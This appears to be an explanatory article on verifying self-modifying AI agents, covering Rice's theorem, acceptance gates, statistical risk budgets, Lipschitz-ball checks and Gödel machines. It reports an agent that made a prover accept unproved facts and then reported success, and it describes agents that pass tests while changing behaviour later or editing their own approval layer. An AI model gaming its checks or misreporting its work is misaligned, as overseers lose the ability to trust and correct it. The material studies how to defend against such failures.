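# Verifying an agent's changes to its own code

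## What does it mean to verify a change an agent makes to itself?

An agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents can edit their own code, settings or learned weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves), which is called self-modification. Verifying a self-modification means establishing that the changed agent has a stated property, for instance that it pursues the same goal as before or still refrains from some harmful action. The subject draws on mathematical logic, the theory of what programs can compute, and software engineering, where people routinely decide whether a new version may replace an old one. Self-modification complicates that decision because the program being changed may also have proposed the change, and may be the one to approve it.

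The idea of machines that improve themselves is older than the systems that have made it practical. In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design more capable machines. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as Lisp code and could rewrite and test them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and notes that EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who read the results and removed unproductive rules. Agents built on large language models now rewrite their own prompts, tools and control code, and in many of these systems an automatic check has replaced the user's review.

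### One program replaces another

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) treats everything that makes up an agent (model file, code, settings) as one string of bits, which can also be read as a number p. A proposed change is another such string, q, which replaces p if the change is accepted. A one-character patch and a complete rewrite are both pairs (p, q), and in either case the question is what q will do. Running q cannot always answer that question, because q may run forever on some inputs without giving an answer.

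It also makes little difference whether p edits its own file or writes a separate program and hands over to it, since both produce a successor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time, because an agent is part of the world it acts on and its future self is one more object in that world. They find the same problem when a human builds an AI system, when an agent relies on its later self, and when an AI system builds something more intelligent than itself. When the successor is a separate program, it is convenient to call the builder the parent and the successor the child.

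In one imaginary task, an agent may write to two registers, which are storage cells in a computer. It gains 20 dollars if the two numbers sum to 8 and multiply to 12, gets nothing if it leaves the registers alone, and loses 1,000 dollars for any other result. School algebra gives the answer, 2 and 6, but the agent may also build a child agent and leave the registers to it. It takes fifty successes to make up for one failure, so a child that is right nine times out of ten is much worse than no child.

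### What changes in a present-day agent

Ren and colleagues describe an agent built on a language model as the model's weights plus a surrounding scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They leave out state that lasts only for a single task, such as the text of the current conversation. On this account, an agent modifies itself when it saves a fact to a memory it will load in later tasks, but not when it only picks up the fact partway through a task.

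An agent's tools and control logic are ordinary program code. The programming language defines what each line does, so a person can read the code and a theorem prover can analyze it. Prompts and memories are also readable text, but no definition specifies how a sentence such as "check the result before writing" affects an agent. The effect depends on the weights of the model that processes the sentence.

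Weights are different because engineers specify how a model learns, by designing the training procedure, but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The paper describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it.

Language models have begun to read weights directly, with mixed results. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) summarises a report by Takehi and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Given a small network's weights, Astra named the game the network had learned to play, and it repaired a failing control network by editing 3.5% of the weights. It could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, which is closer to what a verifier would want to know. Ahmed's own test gave Anthropic's Claude Opus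 5.5 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. The model did local arithmetic well, but it mistook a network trained on satellite pictures for one trained on animal photographs. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs of another network, the model misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. Ahmed's tests were mostly single runs of one model without tools. *Weight Oracles* (2026) reports better results from a language model trained for the task, which reached 99% accuracy on unseen targets in the weight-reading steps at the core of a small transformer (the usual design of language models), with ordinary code combining the steps. Weights are therefore not entirely unreadable, but these networks are very small compared with the ones that drive present-day agents.

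Ren and colleagues add that scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse than weight updates, which require more resources and affect the agent's behaviour as a whole. Weight updates also tend to be the hardest changes to read.

### What one may want to keep

One option is to verify the change against the agent's goal. In the register task, the goal fits on one line, but in other tasks it may not. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent, human or artificial, may be unable to write out exactly what it wants. It is then difficult to guarantee that a successor will serve the goal.

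A safety constraint is a weaker requirement. For example, a child that does nothing satisfies the constraint "Never leave a wrong pair in the registers", though it earns nothing. Because a constraint doesn't cover how well the agent performs, one can sometimes prove it once and let the rest vary. *SEVerA* (2026), a framework for building agents that keep changing, attaches a contract to each call to a language model. A filter samples the model's outputs for one that meets the contract and falls back on verified code if it finds none. The fallback meets the contract whatever the model's weights are, so the guarantee still holds after any later fine-tuning (further training of the weights).

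The agent's ability to judge later changes is easier to overlook. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) treats the layer that governs which self-edits an agent accepts as one of the agent's modifiable parts. An edit to that layer could leave the agent's current behaviour unchanged but spoil every later decision about edits. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that an idealised self-rewriting program can reach any source code through some sequence of self-modifications, so no part of it is structurally immune to change. A stricter evaluator inside the program affects which sequence it follows, but not which programs it can reach. Keeping a rule fixed therefore requires protection from outside the program. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent that edits its own scaffold, keeps the grading code in a separate kernel, which rejects any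 edit that changes even one byte of a kernel-owned file.

### Gates and specifications

The specification is the exact statement of the property that a changed agent must have. A gate is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change, such as a test suite, a human committee, a reward model (a network trained to score outputs) or a proof checker (a program that checks step by step whether a text is a valid formal proof). Moser and colleagues write an automatic gate as a function V(p, q) that always halts and returns 1 for "replace p by q" or 0 for "keep p".

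A sound gate never accepts a change that lacks the required property. A complete gate never rejects a change that has it. Moser and colleagues take improvement as the property and write J(p) for the true quality of p, which no computer need be able to calculate. Their definitions then read, for all p and q:

- sound: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p);
- complete: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1.

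The same two conditions apply to a goal or a safety constraint if "q meets the specification" replaces "J(q) > J(p)". Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. How much it matters to lack one depends on the task. For the registers, a false acceptance can cost 1,000 dollars while a false rejection forgoes only 20 dollars, so the parent should tolerate considerable incompleteness.

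Soundness is always relative to a specification, and the specification can be wrong. Suppose the parent specifies only that the numbers must sum to 8. A child that writes 4 and 4 then passes with a valid proof, but the product is 16 and the money is lost.

Code can pass every proof written for it and still be wrong. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software together with machine-checked proofs, with 49,280 proof obligations in all. In one module, for the SSH protocol that secures remote logins, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. Every obligation was still proved and the opening handshake succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In another module, an encoding routine was right for the smallest set of parameters and wrong for the larger ones. The proofs for both modules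 showed only that the code was free of run-time errors such as overflow and out-of-bounds access. Nobody had specified the order of the SSH fields, so no proof could have caught the swap.

### Proof, test and inspection

A formal proof covers every input, and a proof checker can confirm it no matter who wrote it. A test runs the changed agent on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It covers only those inputs, but it checks the real program and can expose a fault that the specification does not cover. In Philipp's project, for example, known-answer tests for the larger parameter sets caught the encoding error. Inspection means someone reads and thinks about the change or the specification. It is slow and fallible, but it is the main defence against a specification that fails to capture what people wanted.

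Tests can fail to distinguish two updates that later behave differently, a weakness that matters especially for self-modification. For example, two child agents might both write 2 and 6 on every trial run, but one of them writes 4 and 4 after a certain date. *DoppelVet* (2026) calls this verifier equivalence and documents it in both executable programs and natural-language memories. Its remedy is to construct an alternative update that gives the verifier the same evidence, run both updates from the same state, and compare what happens before making either permanent. Over ten rounds of self-updating, this cut the share of runs with any degradation from 30.39% to 0.43%, though that result was measured only on particular runs.

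### What a proof rests on, and who checks

Even a correct proof of the right specification depends on a trusted base, which is the code, hardware and assumptions that must be right for the proof to mean anything. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, list theirs in *What the Proofs Assume*. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works to specification, and the absence of misbehaving devices that write to memory directly. The developers acknowledge that some basic assumptions about the physical world will always remain. Philipp's trusted base also includes the compiler, because the proofs are about the source code and the machine runs the compiled code. The seL4 developers have removed the compiler from their trusted base on some processors by verifying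 its output.

Even a long list of this kind leaves far less to examine than the whole system. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs about software libraries. The proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines, almost none of which a person needs to read. Trust in them depends instead on things such as the theorem statements, the proof checker and the platform it runs on.

The value of the evidence depends partly on who verifies the change. The agent has the code at hand, but it judges the change with the same program whose faults are in question. When an agent in Philipp's project could not complete some proofs, it inserted commands that made the prover accept the missing facts without proof, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed. A second AI system can keep pace with the agent, which a human often cannot, but it may share the agent's mistaken assumptions. Human operators also make mistakes.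 In *Infinity Machine*, two of the verifiers the operator wrote could be exploited for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. An outside body, such as an auditor or a regulator, has less stake in the answer, but it starts with less access and must find out whether the program it examined is the one the operator runs.

### What the parent must establish about the child

If the parent in the register example has not solved the task and wants a child that will, it cannot approve the child by checking the pair the child will write, because it does not know that pair. Anyone who builds something more capable than themselves is usually in this position. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the resulting requirement, called Vingean reflection, that an agent should be able to trust its successor to pursue the agent's goals without predicting exactly what the successor will do.

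The parent can prove a general statement about the child's code: for all numbers x and y, if the child writes x and y, then x + y = 8 and x × y = 12. Suppose the child consists of a neural network that suggests pairs of numbers and a few lines of code that check them. The code adds and multiplies each pair, writes it if both results are right, and otherwise leaves the registers alone. The parent can prove the statement from those few lines without knowing anything about the network's weights, because the check works the same way whatever the weights are. Such a child cannot lose money, so building it is no worse than doing nothing.

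To expect a profit, the parent also needs to know that the network will at some point suggest 2 and 6, and it can't establish this from the guard or by reading the weights. A fallback that tries all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 8 ensures that 2 and 6 get tried, and takes only a little computing time.

The trusted base must also prevent any other part of the child, and any other program on the machine, from writing to the registers. If the machine fills the registers one after the other, a crash between the two writes leaves a 2 in the first register and the old value in the second, which counts as a wrong result. If the child can build children of its own, the statement must also cover what they write. Otherwise the guard protects only one generation.

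This works because the child can check a sum and a product by calculating them. For most actions worth delegating, no such calculation exists, and the child would have to rely on its own proofs about the consequences. The parent would then need to know that whatever the child proves is true. If both reason from the same axioms, the parent cannot prove this, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

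## Can any automatic check judge every proposed change correctly?

A gate that is both sound and complete would accept a change exactly when the changed agent has the required property. If that property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, no program can read the code of every possible program and always judge correctly whether it has the property. This is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

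The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard argument, which can be illustrated with the register task. Suppose a checker could tell, for any child agent, whether it will write 2 and 6. For any program *a* and input *w*, we could build a child that runs *a* on *w* and writes 2 and 6 only after *a* has stopped. This child writes 2 and 6 exactly when *a* stops on *w*, so the checker could tell whether *a* stops. It would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

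Rice's theorem allows correct answers about particular programs. For example, the parent in the register task can prove that a guarded child never writes a wrong pair, because the proof depends on only a few lines of code. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether an edit touches a protected file. Its application to questions about AI is disputed. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that the theorem does not in general prove it undecidable whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. It does apply when a specification defines the correct outputs for each input.

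### A program that reverses the gate's verdict

Moser and colleagues construct a change on which any given gate fails. They use a very simple score: J(p) is 1 if program p, run on the input 0, halts and outputs 1, and otherwise J(p) is 0. Let the current agent p output 0, so that J(p) = 0. The proposed replacement q runs the gate V on the pair (p, q) and then does the following:

- if V(p, q) = 1 (accept), q outputs 0;
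- if V(p, q) = 0 (reject), q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then J(q) = 0 and q is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then J(q) = 1 and q is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. The gate always halts by definition, so q halts too.

To run the gate on itself, q needs access to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that such a program exists. The argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour and takes at least two different values.

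Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for gates, their theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their construction adds an explicit failing case, an extreme version of an agent that learns to satisfy its tests. As in the register task, a cautious designer would have the gate reject q, even if that means missing an improvement.

A less demanding procedure would search a list of proposals and return one improvement whenever the list contains any, instead of judging every proposal. Moser and colleagues prove that this is impossible too, even if the search procedure can read the code of the program that generates the list. Their list contains one new candidate, followed by endless copies of the current agent. The candidate computes which program the search will return, then outputs 0 if that program is the candidate itself and 1 otherwise. If the search returns the candidate, the candidate is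 worthless. If the search returns a copy of the current agent or returns nothing, the candidate is an improvement and the search has missed it.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3. Because it halts on every sequence of flips, it can use only finitely many sequences. An ordinary program could simulate them all, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts the change, and accept if that probability is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate that uses no randomness, and the first theorem rules out such a gate.

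Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and each accept or reject decision gives the proposer some information about the gate. The theorems do not apply to a human reviewer, who is not a program that always halts with an answer, but that is no evidence that a human would judge every change correctly.

### Limits on time and on the number of proposals

Both guarantees hold again if the score itself has a time limit. Let the bounded score of a program be 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Moser and colleagues describe a search that runs the current agent and each of a fixed number of proposals for at most T steps each, then returns the first proposal with a higher bounded score than the agent's. The search also limits the time for generating each proposal, so it always finishes. It returns only programs that raise the bounded score, and it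 always returns one if all the proposals arrive in time and at least one of them raises the score.

The program that reverses the verdict is harmless here because it runs out of time and scores 0 whatever the search returns. It would have to run the whole search, which takes more than T steps because it simulates candidates for up to T steps each.

The same approach works for agents that interact with an environment, under stricter assumptions. The agent must have finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, and a limit on computation at each step. The probabilities and rewards must be computable fractions. The search then calculates the expected reward by going through every possible history. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there could be 10²⁰ histories, so a score that is computable in principle may still require far too much computation in practice.

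A larger problem is that people care about the true score, not the bounded one. Moser and colleagues give a chain of updates in which every step raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the true score counts every task the agent eventually gets right, while the gate counts only right answers within the time limit. The original agent solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for any to count at the gate. Each update makes the agent fast on one task but causes it to fail another.

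| Updates accepted | Right in time (bounded score) | Right but too late | Wrong | Right in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all five updates, and the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as before. This can happen even if nobody is gaming the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically re-evaluating the agent with a larger time budget, which would reveal the loss of answers that take longer to produce. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

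The paper includes a formalisation of its three main theorems in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The theorems are that no gate is both sound and complete, that no search is both sound and complete, and the recovery result under bounded evaluation. The results on randomised gates and on the falling true score have only written proofs, though both are short. A Lean proof can't show that a real test suite or reward model fits the theorem's definitions.

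### Programs written to be checkable

Engineers can usually avoid judging arbitrary programs by accepting only those written in a form they know how to check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make this argument for AI systems. They accept that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether an arbitrary model satisfies a given standard for its outputs, but point out that engineers can start from a finite set of operations proven to meet the standard and build an unlimited number of systems from them. Alignment would then be a property of the architecture rather than something imposed on a finished model. They would also require every such system to reach a final state in a finite number of steps.

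An automatic check can reliably rule out certain errors if it is allowed to reject some good changes too. Ordinary programming already relies on such checks. A type checker, for example, rejects any program whose text breaks certain rules, which excludes a whole class of errors but also excludes some programs that would run correctly. Rice's theorem implies that any check that always halts, accepts some programs and rejects others must accept some program and reject another that behaves identically. The check therefore has to judge partly by how a program is written, so an agent that finds a good change may have to rewrite it, or find a proof for it, before the check accepts it.

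Rewriting is not always possible. If a language guarantees that every program halts, it cannot express some functions that always-halting programs in other languages can compute. Requiring programs to be written in such a language therefore rules out some harmless functions.

Moser and colleagues work out the limits of gates that accept a change only with a proof that it is an improvement. If the proof system is fixed and sound, such a gate is also sound, and it always halts because it only has to check the proof it receives. A computer could list every change the gate would ever accept by generating all possible proofs in turn. But no computer can list all true improvements under the simple score above, because confirming that q improves on p requires knowing that p does not output 1, and if p runs forever, no finite run will show this. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many true improvements,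 since if it missed only finitely many, adding them to the first list would make a complete list.

These limits don't matter if all of an agent's useful changes can be proved correct. How many can be proved depends on what the agent is changing. Control code can be written to follow strict rules, but training produces weights without regard to whether anyone can check them.

### Small risks over many changes

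Many gates in use offer no proof. They measure something about a change and accept it if the result looks good enough, which means they sometimes accept bad changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, asks what happens when such a gate has to judge a long series of changes. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the n-th change if it is unsafe, and let tₙ be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

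- the sum of all δₙ is finite (limited total risk);
- the sum of all tₙ is infinite (no end to accepted improvements).

Any constant risk, however small, violates the first condition. If a gate accepts 1% of unsafe changes and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops 1,000 unsafe changes in a row is about 0.00004. If the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, the gate has a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change. The second condition excludes gates that end up rejecting everything. It treats every accepted safe change as an improvement, even if the change achieves nothing.

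The two conditions conflict when safe and unsafe changes produce overlapping measurements. To admit fewer unsafe changes the gate must accept a narrower range of measurements, and this shuts out safe changes as well. Scrivens expresses the link as a bound:

tₙ ≤ C · δₙᵇ, with 0 < b < 1.

The constant C depends on b and on how far apart the measurements of safe and unsafe changes lie. The bound follows in a few lines from Hölder's inequality, a standard tool for bounding integrals, and Scrivens notes that the bound was already well known for single tests. Its effect on a series of tests depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose δₙ is proportional to 1/n², which has a finite sum. With b = 2/3, tₙ is then at most a constant times 1/n^(4/3), which also has a finite sum, so the gate accepts only a finite number of improvements on average, however long the process runs. The same is true whenever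 δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, provided the overlap is great enough.

The conflict has an exception when the risks are 1/(n ln² n). These risks also have a finite sum, but they fall so slowly that the bound no longer forces the acceptances to have a finite sum. Scrivens concedes that the best possible classifier can in principle meet both conditions with such a schedule. The conflict therefore does not apply to all classifiers, and the result for a fixed number of changes is more useful.

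If one million changes share a total risk budget of 1, it is best to split the budget evenly, which gives each change a risk of one in a million. Suppose the gate measures one number for each change, and the measurements of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width, with the centre of the safe curve one standard deviation higher. To accept only one unsafe change in a million, the gate must set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the centre of the unsafe curve. That is 3.75 standard deviations above the centre of the safe curve, so only about 87 in a million safe changes would pass.

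The figure applies only if all million proposals are safe. If only one in five were safe, about 17 would pass. The number of acceptances also grows very slowly with the length of the run, from about 9 in a hundred changes to 33 in ten thousand and 87 in a million.

The number of safe changes that pass depends even more on the separation. By the same formula, about 3,000 safe changes would pass at a separation of 2, and about 40,000 at a separation of 3. Scrivens measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 on three simulated robots, where no more than one or two changes in a million would pass.

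A gate can often increase the separation by testing each change more thoroughly. This is how Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, keep accepting improvements under a limited risk budget. They allow the k-th test a risk of δ/[k(k+1)], and these risks add up to δ, so the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ. The risks fall like 1/k², which under Scrivens's assumptions would bring improvement to a halt. But Wu and colleagues let the number of test cases grow. For scores between 0 and 1, a true improvement of size μ passes with probability at least 1 − η if the number of cases exceeds

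(2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/η))²,

where α is the risk allowed for that test. To detect an improvement of 0.05 nine times out of ten, this takes about 8,400 cases at a risk of 1 in 20 and about 21,900 at a risk of one in a million. Cutting the risk by a factor of 50,000 thus costs less than three times as much testing. Scrivens's 87 is the result of holding the evidence per change fixed.

More testing helps only if the difference shows up in the tests. It would not show up for the child agent that changes its behaviour after a certain date. Wu and colleagues also assume that the test cases give valid fresh evidence after the candidate is finalized, and that no change can alter the evaluator or the record of the risk budget.

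*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a similar budget and also tries to correct for the way an accepted edit changes the conditions under which the gate judges it. The individual statistical methods are established, but there is no proof that combining them is safe, and the gate may keep rejecting changes indefinitely.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a gate that limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent worse by more than a set tolerance. This is a looser requirement than limiting the chance of accepting any bad change. They tested the gate on question-answering and programming tasks with two language models, against a greedy gate that accepts any change with a higher validation score. On average, 45.59% of the changes the greedy gate accepted were no improvement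 or made the agent worse, compared with 2.78% for the new gate. The new gate also led to higher final scores than stricter statistical gates. The looser requirement seems sensible when bad changes cause only small losses in accuracy. It is a poor choice when a single bad change can do lasting damage, because a 5% limit still allows an expected 50 harmful changes among 1,000 accepted ones.

### A safe region around a known network

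Scrivens contrasts the 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for a gate that verifies changes and never accepts an unsafe one. This gate is a Lipschitz-ball verifier. It needs a network with weights θ₀ that is already known to be safe with some margin m, for example a robot controller that never brings the robot closer than m to an obstacle. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the weights. The gate accepts new weights θ if

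‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L,

that is, if they lie inside a ball of radius m/L around the old ones. The path then shifts by less than m, so the robot still misses every obstacle. The guarantee covers only the situations in which someone established the margin, but the check is very cheap. For a controller with 240 weights it took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a full simulation.

The figure of 500,000 is a million multiplied by an assumed acceptance rate of one half. Whether that rate is realistic depends on the size of the changes. In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), the classifiers for this controller judged random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. At that size, the ball accepts fewer than one change in a million. It reaches acceptance rates of 50% to 100% only for changes about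 thirty times smaller. The comparison therefore uses much larger changes for the classifiers than for the ball.

Every accepted change lies inside the ball, within m/L of the starting point, so the number of accepted changes is a poor measure of progress. When Scrivens searched for the best controller inside one ball, performance rose by about 3%.

Moving beyond one ball requires establishing that a new network is safe and drawing a new ball around it. Over ten successive balls, the controller improved by about 10%, but in the run that Scrivens tabulates, the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050. On a simulated robot arm with added obstacles, one of five series produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks, though the method is supposed to produce none. The Lipschitz constants in these experiments were estimates. An unlimited series of verified improvements needs an unlimited supply of known-safe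 starting points, which have to come from the compute-intensive simulation.

The bound on classifiers assumes that unsafe changes can fall wherever safe ones can. That assumption fails if the gate can measure the distance from θ₀, because the ball contains only safe changes. Checking that distance is itself a simple yes-or-no classification, so the bound does not cover every classifier. In Scrivens's comparison, the ball verifier differs from the classifiers because it has a known safe point and a limit on how fast behaviour can change around it, whereas they have only overlapping measurements.

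Scrivens also tried the ball on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, changing 147,456 added weights. A change counted as "safe" if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning. The test did not measure harmful output or the model's goals. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe by this standard, but so were 92 of 100 outside it.

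The experiment barely tests the formula for the radius. Scrivens estimated L from random changes and multiplied it by a safety factor of five, which gave 0.168. With a margin of 16.31, m/L is about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the size of the starting weights. If any of the eight unsafe changes lay within 97 of the starting point, the estimate of L was too low. Fifty safe samples alone would not rule out that up to about 6% of changes in the ball are unsafe.

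The companion paper extends the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, and uses a check closer to what "safety" usually means. The ball approved 79% of 200 fine-tuning steps. The model passed a check with 10 adversarial prompts all 42 times the check was needed, and the method reported no violations. Scrivens then repeated the run with 50 prompts. The ball approved almost as many steps, 75.5%, but the model failed the stricter check 20 times out of 49 and did not meet the safety standard at the end.

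## Can an agent prove that rewriting its own code is an improvement?

An agent can in principle prove that a rewrite is an improvement if it starts with a formal description of itself, its goal and its surroundings, and if a proof exists that it has time to find. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes an agent that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility, a measure of how well it is expected to meet its goal. The logician Kurt Gödel's formulas about their own provability inspired the design and its name.

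### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. The initial problem solver acts in the world, and can be any existing learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are worth making. In the standard version, utility is the expected sum of all rewards from the present time step t to the last step of the machine's life, T:

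u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)].

Here, s is the machine's state, Env is the environment's state, and r is the reward at each step. Computation uses up steps, so a machine that searches for too long loses reward.

The searcher reasons from axioms stored in the initial software. They are of six kinds:

- hardware axioms, for how each instruction changes the machine's state;
- reward axioms, for which inputs count as reward and what computation and actions cost;
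- environment axioms, for how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs;
- the usual axioms of arithmetic, probability and text handling;
- initial-state axioms, for the starting contents of storage, including the machine's own code;
- utility axioms, for the goal.

The machine's software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as the program that reverses a gate's verdict can access its own code.

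The searcher finds proofs by running small programs called proof techniques. A technique can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, delete a line, record an observed fact about the machine's state, propose a rewrite, or test whether the proof is finished. None of these steps can add an invalid line, so the finished proof needs no further checking.

The searcher gives each technique time in proportion to its probability, which is lower for longer techniques. If a technique with probability P needs f steps to produce a proof, the search takes at most about f/P steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal up to a constant factor, but the factor can be enormous. With 10 possible instructions, a technique of 20 instructions has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰.

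The search succeeds when a proof ends in the target theorem. A single bit in storage, the switchbit, determines whether the machine hands control to the program that carries out the rewrite. The target theorem is

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

In words, expected utility is higher if the machine switches at time t₁ than if it keeps its current code and continues searching. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking takes time. If too little time remains before t₁, the machine does not switch. Otherwise the new program takes over and may rewrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

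### Why the rewrite is "globally optimal"

A method that accepts the first improvement it finds can miss a larger one. The target theorem guards against this because the right-hand side of its inequality already includes every rewrite the unmodified machine might find later. If a better rewrite were worth waiting for, the inequality would be false. Schmidhuber therefore calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal.

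"Globally optimal" here means only that making the rewrite is better than waiting for what this particular searcher would find, even if a better program exists. A machine with a poor searcher would gain little by waiting, so even a mediocre rewrite can be globally optimal.

The argument also covers rewrites of the proof searcher, which is part of the software that the axioms describe. Schmidhuber expects the machine to usually keep searching for proofs and only speed up parts of the search. But if the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete the searcher.

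### A faster subroutine

Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 steps left and spends half of them on tasks and half on proof search. Each task takes 10 steps, 6 of them to sort a list, and earns 1 dollar, with part payment for unfinished work. Installing any rewrite takes 1,000 steps, and the axioms imply that no code can finish a task in fewer than 7 steps. The proof searcher finds a routine that sorts the list in 3 steps, which would cut each task to 7. It proposes a rewrite that installs this routine and deletes the searcher, which frees every remaining step for tasks.

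| Choice | Total earnings |
|---|---|
| Never rewrite | $50,000 |
| Rewrite now | $142,714 |
| Search for 100,000 more steps, then make the best possible rewrite | $133,429 |

The proof does not require these totals. Each step of waiting earns 5 cents instead of about 14, and no later rewrite can make up the loss because tasks can't get any faster. The inequality therefore holds however long the search would have continued. Schmidhuber makes the same point about a subroutine of the searcher itself, where the machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either one.

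Without the lower limit of 7 steps, the searcher might find code that finishes a task in 2 steps. If finding it took another 100,000 steps, the machine would earn $454,500 by waiting for it, so the rewrite that deletes the searcher is bad and its target theorem is false. The machine would do better to install the faster sorting routine now and keep the searcher, earning $456,143 if the search still took 100,000 steps. To prove this in advance, however, the machine has to reason about what its searcher will accept after the rewrite.

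### Missing proofs and false axioms

If its axioms are true, a Gödel machine accepts only rewrites that are improvements, but it can miss some. Schmidhuber acknowledges that it must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too much time or storage. He adds that people cannot do much either if no proof exists, but people often adopt a change because it did well in trials, without proving anything. A Gödel machine can adopt a change based on trials only if its axioms let it prove from the results that the change raises the expected reward.

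Small changes may be easier to justify than complete rewrites. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that setting off now is at least as good as staying, and plan the rest later. This example relaxes the target theorem by replacing > with ≥, so the agent can make any rewrite that it proves is no worse than keeping its current code.

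False axioms are more dangerous because they can yield valid proofs of bad changes. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes consistent axioms, meaning axioms that do not lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can still be false, in which case the theorem's conclusion may not hold in the real world. Suppose the axioms for the sorting task wrongly rule out lists of more than 100 items, and the faster routine crashes on longer lists. The machine could prove that the routine is an improvement, install it, and crash on the first long list.

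The machine might also encounter a long list before it rewrites anything. It can record this observation as a theorem, which would contradict the axiom that rules out long lists. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove the target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions. If the axioms only made long lists improbable, observing one would not contradict them. He thinks probabilistic axioms may also be the most realistic way to describe the hardware, since physical hardware makes errors.

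The designer must also describe the environment formally. The axioms may describe it as fully predictable, or assume only that its responses follow some computable probability distribution. Weaker assumptions are more likely to be true, but the searcher can prove less from them.

### An unfinished implementation

Schmidhuber left open which theorems a designer should supply as extra axioms so that a practical machine would not have to prove them from scratch. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, worked on an implementation with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. He described its progress in the MIRI interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013).

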